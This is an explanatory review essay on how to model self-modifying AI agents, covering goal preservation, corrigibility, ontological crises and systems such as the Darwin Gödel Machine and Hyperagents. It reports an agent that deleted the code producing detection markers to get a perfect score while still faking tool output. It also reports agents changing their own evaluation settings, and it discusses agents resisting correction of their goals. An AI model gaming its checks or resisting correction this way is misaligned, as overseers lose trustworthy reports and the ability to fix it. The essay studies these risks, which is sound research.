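One could instead describe the agent at the level of physics, since no agent can change the laws of nature. Goertzel argues roughly this against Kampis. He relies on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 result that a quantum computer can simulate, to any desired accuracy, any system that obeys quantum mechanics. Quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines, although they can be faster. If quantum mechanics is right, then molecular soups and rebuilt processors seem computable, apart from the effects of chance.

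Even so, a model of the agent needs variables and a starting state as well as laws. For the shop agent's software, the starting state is three text files and an interpreter, which anyone can copy exactly. But nobody could measure the exact state of a chip, let alone of the factory that will make the next one. The laws of physics also have no variables for orders or boxes of screws, so the owner would have to work out which arrangements of particles count as an order. Since the same laws apply to every other agent, she could learn almost nothing about this one from the laws alone.

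She therefore has to decide what counts as part of the agent. Each choice requires something different to stay fixed:

| Part of the agent | What has to stay fixed | What counts as input |
|---|---|---|
| The three files | The interpreter | Sales figures and random numbers |
| The files and the interpreter | The processor | The same |
| The files, the interpreter and the processor | The rule for simulating a chip from its design | The same, plus any differences between a chip and its design |
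| All of these and the chip factory | The laws of physics | The same sales figures and random numbers, plus everything else that enters the factory |

The boundary has to enclose everything the agent can change that affects how its files run. Otherwise, the agent can alter the supposedly fixed rule by replacing something outside the boundary, such as a processor that the description took for granted. But if the boundary is too wide, the description needs a starting state that no one can measure. Lu similarly argues that a teacher or a database can belong to the system or to its surroundings, but its answers have to be counted in one or the other.

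If an agent can edit only software, its owner can include everything it can edit in her description and treat the processor as fixed. If the agent can order new processors, she can keep the description manageable by testing each chip against its design before the agent moves its files to it. These tests can't cover every input, but they would catch many defects that would make her description wrong.

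## What stays fixed when an agent rewrites its objective?

People often model an agent by giving it a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and predicting that it will choose the action with the highest expected number. The shop agent's objective file serves as its utility function. When the agent edits that file, the interpreter's rule still holds, but predictions based on the old objective may fail. Anyone who models the agent as pursuing one goal therefore needs a reason to expect that goal to last.

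### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their goals unless something counteracts this, because an agent judges a proposed change of goal by the goal it has now. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If somebody gave it the goal of burning books, its future self would destroy what it now values, so it has good reason to refuse the change. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists learning to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

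Omohundro allows some exceptions. If an agent's goal is about its own stored utility function, editing that function may be the best way to achieve the goal. An agent that is short of memory might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. An agent under threat might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and let its enemies see this desire to deter them. A very poor agent might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals.

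In each case the change serves the old goal, so the argument holds. But the agent's later behavior may no longer be predictable from that goal. If deterrence fails, the agent takes its costly revenge, although doing so after the attack works against its old goal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the related argument that agents will try to survive. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but we can't conclude that it will try to survive unless we know its other goals and their weights. This objection is weaker against the argument about goal preservation, because a utility function already weighs all the agent's goals against each other. Even so, an agent that put enough weight on letting its owner make changes would accept a new objective.

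### Three ways to value an edited future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that goal preservation depends on how the agent calculates the value of an edit. In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step $t$: an action in the world, and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have at the next step. Each utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later scores count for less. If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, the three ways to value a choice are:

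$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{edited}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}$ is the average outcome if the agent's present policy keeps making the decisions. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{edited}}$ is the average outcome if the edited agent makes them, as it really will. The hedonistic agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then, while the other two always use their current one.

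Suppose the shop agent has two weeks left to run, with no discounting. Under its objective, a week scores 0.5 if the agent orders screws and 0 if it doesn't. In the first week the agent orders screws and can also replace its objective with "every week scores 1". Under the new objective all actions score the same, so suppose the agent stops ordering.

| Agent | Value of making the edit | Value of not making it | Choice |
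|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Rejects the edit |

The hedonistic agent uses the new objective for both weeks. The ignorant agent uses the old one but expects to keep ordering screws whatever its objective is. Only the realistic agent sees that its edited self would stop. (If the edited agent happened to keep ordering, the realistic agent would be indifferent too.)

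Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that gives 1 to everything is an optimal policy. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function this way, and then it only has to make sure nobody changes the function back. No edit changes the value the ignorant agent calculates, so that agent might damage itself by accident. The shop agent's original updater is of this kind, which is why it accepted the tripled shelf penalty.

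The positive result is the theorem about realistic agents, which shows that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy the agent adopts will act just as well by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would do worse after some observation. Because the agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, adopting this successor would lower the expected total utility. A perfect optimiser would therefore keep its present policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

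The agent can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its calculations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) argued that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. He proved that one optimal policy makes no modifications, and Everitt and colleagues later showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless ones.

A preserved goal may still be a bad one. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible. It can keep this goal and increase the number without playing. Everitt and colleagues likewise point out that their theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the chessboard program that supplies its rewards.

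### Goals that allow correction

A realistic agent protects its original objective even if somebody wrote it badly. If the shop's owner forgot to penalise late deliveries, the agent would resist her attempt to add the penalty. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value would want to modify itself to stop learning.

One way around this is to put the learning inside a function that doesn't change. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) distinguishes changes of utility that are part of an agent's definition from changes the agent chooses. It also describes a single unchanging function equivalent to a proposal for learning values. For example, the shop agent's objective could be "score each week as the owner would, judging by everything she has said so far". Her comments would change the scores but not the objective,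 so the agent would have no reason to block them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that let an agent accept updates to them. It calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if an agent with that goal accepts correction and any agents the goal gives it reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without the second condition, an agent could let its owner correct it but build a helper that the owner couldn't correct. The agent also shouldn't want a new goal for its own sake. This can be tested by capping the value of a future with a changed goal at the value of the same future with the old goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, the old goal gives the agent a reason to tamper with it.

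### Agents that are almost perfect

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action and knows what each edit will do. (An agent that relies on proofs often can't establish this about a successor, because of the Löbian obstacle.) In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices are only nearly the best. They call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if the expected discounted value of its choice is at most $\varepsilon$ below the maximum.

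They prove that an agent that meets this standard at the start can, by step $t$, be losing as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

of the value still available from then on. The second term is the most that any agent can get. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent can accept a very large loss if it comes late enough.

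For example, let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and suppose that a good order earns 1 point a week. The agent can earn at most 10 points after discounting. Suppose also that it follows a series of policies, each of which installs the next. The first 66 place good orders, and the rest order nothing. Judged on the first day, this plan loses less than 0.01 points, so it meets the standard. But from week 67 on, the agent earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.5$, this could happen after only eight good weeks.

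An agent that can't modify itself and always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice never gets into this position, because it meets the same standard every week. A self-modifying agent can replace itself with one that doesn't.

Other imperfections do less harm. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent's possible loss doesn't grow over time if it optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. The agent keeps making the best choices by its own standards, which are nearly right. For instance, if its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, with or without self-modification.

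These worst cases assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody can correct it. Most ε-optimizers might do much better. But the result shows that near-perfect choices today don't guarantee that the original utility function will still describe the agent in a year.

### Edits that destroy guarantees of learning

An agent may also lose the ability to learn from its experience. An edit can raise the agent's score on the data it has while weakening the conditions it needs to learn from more data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this danger the *utility–learning tension* in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

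In the standard definition from learning theory, which is used here, a family of prediction rules is learnable if some procedure, given enough examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in the family. The number of examples needed may depend on how accurate and how certain we want to be, but not on the distribution the examples are drawn from. The family's *VC dimension*, a measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

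In one example, an agent labels numbers between −1 and 1 according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A degree-1 polynomial has at most one cut-off point, so it can label two numbers in all four ways but can't label three increasing numbers plus, minus, plus. The VC dimension of degree-1 polynomials is therefore 2, and each further degree adds one. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the current data, and nothing limits the degree, the VC dimension can grow without limit.

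Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is some finite $K$ such that

$$\mathrm{VC}\left(\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}} H\right)\le K.$$

The union contains every rule in every family $H$ that the agent could reach by its own edits. Limiting the VC dimension of each family doesn't necessarily limit that of the union. A family with one rule has VC dimension 0, but if the agent can move among infinitely many such families, their union may have infinite VC dimension.

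Under one proposal, every edit must pass two checks. The agent's error on separate validation data must fall by a fixed margin, and its new family of models must lie inside a larger family whose VC dimension is capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least some amount $\tau$, which limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten edits.

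The shop's owner could set such a limit by keeping the policy file under one kilobyte. There are fewer than $2^{8193}$ such files, so they can't label more than 8,192 examples in every possible way. But collecting that many examples would take her over 150 years of weekly sales, so the limit would be of little use to her.

The theorem is about a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. Without that guarantee, the agent may still learn well from the data it actually gets, as large neural networks often do. Wang and colleagues also assume that the agent's utility directly rewards greater flexibility when they prove that the agent will destroy the guarantee.

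*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to human feedback. Corrections are also examples to learn from, so an agent that can no longer generalise from a limited number of examples may not respond properly to correction. Unlike the realistic agent, whose goal gives it a reason to resist correction, this agent might be impossible to correct even without such a reason.

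### A goal about things that no longer exist

An agent can also lose its goal without editing it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. Suppose the agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it replaces this model with a quantum one that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal may no longer determine which states of the room it should prefer.

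The shop agent could have the same problem. Its objective subtracts a point for every customer who leaves without screws. If the shop moves online and the agent adopts a new model with accounts and shopping baskets, there is no longer a physical shop for customers to leave. The objective file is unchanged, but it doesn't specify whether an abandoned basket counts as a lost customer.

de Blanc's solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. If $U$ is the utility function on old states and $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones, the agent can evaluate a new state by first applying $\phi$ and then taking the average of $U$. To choose $\phi$, it looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

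He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best translation in ten runs matched the two ends correctly and split the middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end.

The method works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc says it isn't practical for large ones. The method also chooses the translation that best preserves predictions, which may not preserve what people cared about. An abandoned basket might be the best predictor of a lost sale even if most people who abandon one never meant to buy anything.

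Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem because their utility functions score histories of actions and observations, which still exist when the agent's model changes. De Blanc considers similarly defining a goal by what the agent perceives, but objects that we usually care about the world itself, and that an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents the world. Hibbard instead describes what matters by specifications, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. The owner could then specify what a lost customer is like without knowing which variables the model will use, but she would still have to foresee enough to recognise one online.

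### Is there a last criterion?

If an agent can change its criterion for accepting edits, it seems to need a second criterion to judge that change, and a third to judge changes to the second. Koch calls this difficulty the "evaluative lock". If the old criterion approves its replacement, the change still depends on the old one. If some other criterion approves it, we have to ask where that one came from.

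Koch argues that each judgment needs a criterion that stays fixed while the agent makes that judgment, though the agent can change it afterwards. This stops the regress without requiring a final criterion, just as a country can always have a president without having the same one forever.

The criteria can therefore drift a long way. Once the shop agent had tripled its shelf penalty, for example, it would reject a reorder threshold that its first objective favoured. A perfect realistic agent's criteria wouldn't drift like this, because the agent would consider the later decisions before making the first edit.

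Wang and colleagues face a similar regress, since an agent that can edit their two checks might weaken them. They suggest making the checks impossible to edit, having an outside party enforce them, or requiring every new version of the checks to preserve the same limit on flexibility. With the last option, the agent could eventually replace every line of the original checks, but the limit would stay fixed. They don't claim to have solved the regress. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every possible new version whether it preserves the limit, so the agent would have to reject versions it couldn't verify.

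### Does deep self-modification destroy identity?

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that sufficiently deep self-modification may leave nothing that identifies the agent as the same one. The paper represents the agent's possible states as directions in a vector space, with three operators that act on them. $U$ updates the agent, $D$ gives a different label to each of its parts, and $R$, which is built from $D$, represents the agent to itself.

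Two operators $U$ and $D$ *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result, that is, if their *commutator* $[U,D]=UD-DU$ is zero. Perrier represents a criterion of identity by a projector $\Pi$, an operator that keeps one part of the space and removes the rest. The agent has unconditional identity if some $\Pi$, other than the trivial ones that keep everything or nothing, commutes with $U$, $D$ and $R$.

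The main theorem is that

$$[U,R]=\sum_j A_j\,[U,D]\,B_j$$

for some operators $A_j$ and $B_j$. So if updating and labelling don't commute, then updating and self-representation usually don't either, unless the terms cancel. In *class A* systems, $U$ fails to commute with the projector onto any of the labelled parts. Perrier compares these systems to the liar paradox and concludes that their identity depends on which structure an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

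A small example shows that this doesn't follow. In a system with four states, let $U$ swap state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, and let $D$ and $R$ both label the states 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every update changes the state, so this is a class A system. But the projector that keeps states 1 and 2 commutes with all three operators, so the system has unconditional identity by Perrier's definition. States 1 and 2 might be two reorder thresholds under the original objective, and states 3 and 4 the same thresholds under another. Each update then changes the agent's threshold but leaves its objective the same.

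If $U$ instead moves the system from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, no such projector exists. But the same is true of a traffic light that cycles through red, red and amber, green, and amber. $U$ and $D$ fail to commute because the colour changes, but $D$ stays the same, so the light doesn't rewrite how anyone distinguishes its colours. The condition therefore doesn't pick out agents that modify their own way of telling things apart.

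We can also easily recognise the traffic light as the same one because it always follows the same cycle. In Perrier's formalism, that cycle is $U$. So a system can fail this identity test even though a fixed rule describes everything it does.

### A fixed rule without a fixed goal

An unchanging utility function can always be found to fit an agent's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for the function that gives 1 when the latest action is what the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. For the shop agent and all its future edits, this function would give 1 to every order that the interpreter and first-day files lead to. It would stay the same however often the agent rewrote its objective. But we would have to run the agent to calculate it, and we could construct one just as easily for an agent that always did the opposite. Such a function only restates the agent's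 fixed rule as a goal and doesn't explain any of its choices.

A goal explains an agent's edits if we can state it separately and use it to predict which edits the agent will reject. The original utility function does this for a perfect realistic agent. We can predict that a hedonistic agent will seek an objective that is easy to satisfy, but not what it will order once everything scores 1. The shop agent's original updater keeps every edit to the objective, so the objective is of little use in predicting which ones the agent will accept.

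The shop's owner can therefore have an exact model of her agent without knowing what it will be trying to do next year. She can still run a copy, but she can't rule out a huge order on the grounds that it would lose too many points, because the agent may have deleted the shelf penalty by then. To make that prediction safely, she could keep the objective where the agent can't edit it, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection standards come from outside it. She could also give the agent an updater that works out what the edited agent would do and scores the result by the current objective, but this would make a mistake in that objective harder to correct.

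## What changes and what stays fixed in the self-modifying agents built so far

Most engineers have kept the objective where the agent can't edit it. The agents they built in 2025 and 2026 rewrite their own prompts, tools and code, and a few rewrite the procedure that improves them. But each still depends on parts it doesn't change, such as a language model or a set of tests. If describing those parts were enough to describe the agent well, its self-modification would matter little to anyone trying to model it.

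### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires. Their agent is a Python program that calls a language model to solve programming tasks, so improving the agent is itself a programming task. It began with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

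The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. It then repeats four steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. A second language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
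4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. But once the better agent has ten children, its weight is down to 0.045. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has hardly tried.

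On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains are more informative than the scores. The useful edits included a tool that replaces a single passage in a file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

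Control experiments show how much of this came from self-modification. When the first agent did all the editing, so that the editor never improved, the SWE-bench score still reached 39.0%. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the score reached 23.0%. Removing the archive therefore lowered the score more than removing the self-improving editor, although the archive is a part of the system that no agent can change.

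### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that does better on coding tests will also be better at improving itself. Test scores aren't always a good guide, though. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, therefore ranks an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants about 35%, while agent B solves 30% and its descendants about 45%. Ranking agents by their own scores puts A first, but ranking them by clade puts B first.

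The true value of a clade depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system estimates it from the descendants it has already made. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true values could simulate the original Gödel machine. But finding those values is as hard as predicting the outcome of every possible series of edits. According to The Decoder, the system changes its architecture and control logic but not its language model, and it matched or beat human-designed agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

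### Agents that rewrite their own improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that requests improvements, and no agent can edit it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved this procedure into the editable program. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can change any of the code, including the task agent's and its own. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. The archive works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

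Over five runs, the median score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The system's score at predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of that rise means little. But when the researchers kept the first meta agent from changing, the median score was still 0 after 100 rounds, so a meta agent that couldn't improve usually failed to fix even the format.

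Another experiment separately tested the meta agent, the part that makes improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on other tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave each 50 rounds to produce agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent's median gain was zero, while the evolved ones produced large gains. This is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements, not only at the tasks it trained on. Among other things, it had given itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance.

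Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that this improvement speeds up or continues forever. In paper review and a robotics task, their system showed no statistically significant advantage over a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task by hand.

Other recent systems edit their improvers too. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), MetaSkill-Evolve updates its task-specific skills quickly and the skill that controls improvement more slowly. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) presents a robot system that rewrites the instructions for writing the software around its model. But *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys agents with real or simulated bodies and finds that few change their own improvement process.

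The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes its tests. Earlier systems were designed on the assumption that a test remains valid as the agent improves, but this one evolves the agents and their evaluators together, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, write that it does this in separate periods to keep the target stable. This fits Koch's argument that a criterion has to stay fixed only while the agent uses it to judge.

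### What each system can rewrite

The three best-documented systems differ in only one or two of the parts they can edit:

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley–Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and other agent code | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes improvements | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except in a preliminary experiment |
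| Benchmark and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hardware | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents also run in sandboxes meant to keep them from affecting the rest of the computer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even when the improver is editable, some rules for testing and accepting new agents may not be.

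Some other systems change weights. GENOME uses evolutionary methods to change a small set of extra weights that engineers attach to a language model. But no system in the table changes the model that writes its edits.

### Does the fixed part describe the agent?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues print the main loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine as about a dozen lines of pseudocode, which stay the same throughout a run. The most important line is

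```
c ← p.modify(p)
```

In this line, the parent `p` applies its current editing method to itself to produce the child `c`. The line covers every later editing method, like the shop agent's Sunday rule. In the control experiment with a fixed editor, the line is instead `c ← g0.modify(p)`, where `g0` is the first agent.

The loop describes the process that surrounds the agents, and it would be the same if they did a different kind of task. Reproducing the actual run would also require the first agent's code, the test tasks, the language models' weights, and the random numbers used to choose parents and generate text. The researchers used the models through the companies' online services and didn't have the weights, so they couldn't have written down a complete fixed description of their system, although one existed in principle.

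The language model writes every edit, and an edit's value depends heavily on which model the agent calls. Treating the model's replies as inputs from outside the agent could therefore leave out an important part of how the agent changes. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its edits raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The edits that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the score by barely one percentage point with either Claude model. These Polyglot figures give little support to the conclusion Zhang, Hu and colleagues draw from the results, that the improvements carry over to other models.

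STOP, a system from 2024, supports the same conclusion. Its improver program rewrites other programs to raise a score, and then rewrites itself. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. It also cites a comparison in which rewriting the software around a model didn't consistently beat letting the model do more computation on each task with the same budget.

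The frozen model is therefore best counted as part of the agent, which means these agents change much less of themselves than "rewrites its own code" suggests. Even so, someone with the weights couldn't tell just by inspecting them which edits the model would write, and would probably have to run the system to find out.

Because the loop is fixed, we can predict some things about a run before it starts. For example, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces at most 80 new agents, and a time limit stops each of them from working forever. The agents can't edit either limit.

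The loop has variables for an agent's code, its score and its number of children, but none for particular tools. One early agent, number 24 in the SWE-bench run, gained a tool for replacing a unique passage of text, and many later agents built on it. The definition of an agent as "any Python program" included this tool from the start, but the researchers learned which tools mattered only by looking at the archive afterwards. This supports the practical side of Kauffman and Roli's argument about unforeseen uses, but not their claim that mathematics can't model how new uses arise, since a fixed loop produced this one.

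The experiments can't test the deeper disagreements. All three systems in the table are ordinary software running on ordinary computers, so a fixed interpreter covers them by design, whatever their scores. None of them makes its own processor, so they also leave open whether Rosen was right about organisms.

### Changing what the score measures

An evaluation can also stop measuring what it should, even if nobody changes its code. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without running it. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

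To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and for using tools.

One agent scored 1.67 by finding and removing imitation output. Another got a perfect 2 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it still produced imitation output. It had disobeyed its instructions by deleting the code that added the markers the checker looked for.

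The checker was outside the agent, and the agent couldn't see the checking code. But the checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, so the researchers could have listed every fixed file correctly and still been wrong about what the score measured. The agent could get around the checker without an edit as elaborate as the self-referring one in Moser and colleagues' theorem on gates.

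The researchers noticed that such gaming was more common when the agents could see the checking code. In the main experiments, the model that requested improvements could even see the hidden tests for the tasks. The researchers inspected the agents' logs and edits by hand and found no sign that any agent had stored the answers.

OpenAI says that some of its agents changed the settings of their own evaluation in July 2026. Any description that treated those settings as fixed was wrong from then on, because it left them out of the part of the system that the agents could modify.

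### Do these agents have a model of themselves?

Von Neumann held that machines below a minimum size can make only machines simpler than themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar threshold. On their account, an agent can keep improving without outside help only if it can simulate itself well enough to find out what to change. This ability, which they call introspection, is a demanding form of capture because the agent must model itself.

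They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that meets the condition. The program $e$ obtains its own text, simulates itself for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and outputs an edited version:

$$e'=M(V(f_T(e))).$$

Here $f_T$ is the simulator, $V$ the evaluator and $M$ the editor. Each always finishes, so every round ends.

Their main theorem states that any program of this kind can turn itself into any other through a series of such edits. They conclude that no safety rule in a program's own text is secure, and that hard limits must be kept where the program cannot write.

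The theorem is false as stated. Its proof replaces the program's editor with one that goes through all possible texts, but a program makes only the edits that its own editor produces. If the editor $M$ always returns the text unchanged, the program fits the paper's definition and never changes. An agent can therefore keep a safety rule in its own text if its editor provably never touches that rule. The advice to put limits outside the agent is still sensible when the editor is a language model, because we have no such proof for any language model.

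They also prove that a program that can make any edit to itself must contain a compressed description of itself, assuming that nothing outside the program supplies its text. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read their code from files, so the theorem doesn't show that they need an internal description.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang ran no experiments of their own. Instead, they reviewed other researchers' tests of language models and grouped them by the four abilities they think introspection requires:

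| Ability | Some of the evidence | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what it can do | Larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are right. | Partial |
| Predicting its own behaviour | One model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it. A study of 21 models of language found no such advantage in judging grammar. | Weak |
| Finding its own errors | Reflection sometimes reinforces a mistake instead of correcting it. | Unreliable |
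| Using this knowledge to improve | Gains from self-revision level off after a few rounds. | Shallow |

They call this combination "quasi-introspection". They also point out that a language model has no established way to access its own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text it can read at once. An agent that rewrites only the code around the model therefore lacks a description of the model itself, which produces most of the agent's behavior.

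This is a reasonable summary of what current models lack, but it doesn't establish a threshold. The reviewed tests mostly measure how well models know their own answers and abilities, which is different from predicting what an edit to their code will do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also have no way to measure how close a system is to the threshold. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without a complete self-model, by trying its edits on outside tasks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would reply that it depends on those tasks and so isn't improving by itself. Their conjecture is then about agents that work without outside tests, and it has little bearing on how far an agent can improve with them.

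The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides more direct evidence about self-knowledge. Each parent could read all of its own Python code before editing it, yet nearly half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code.
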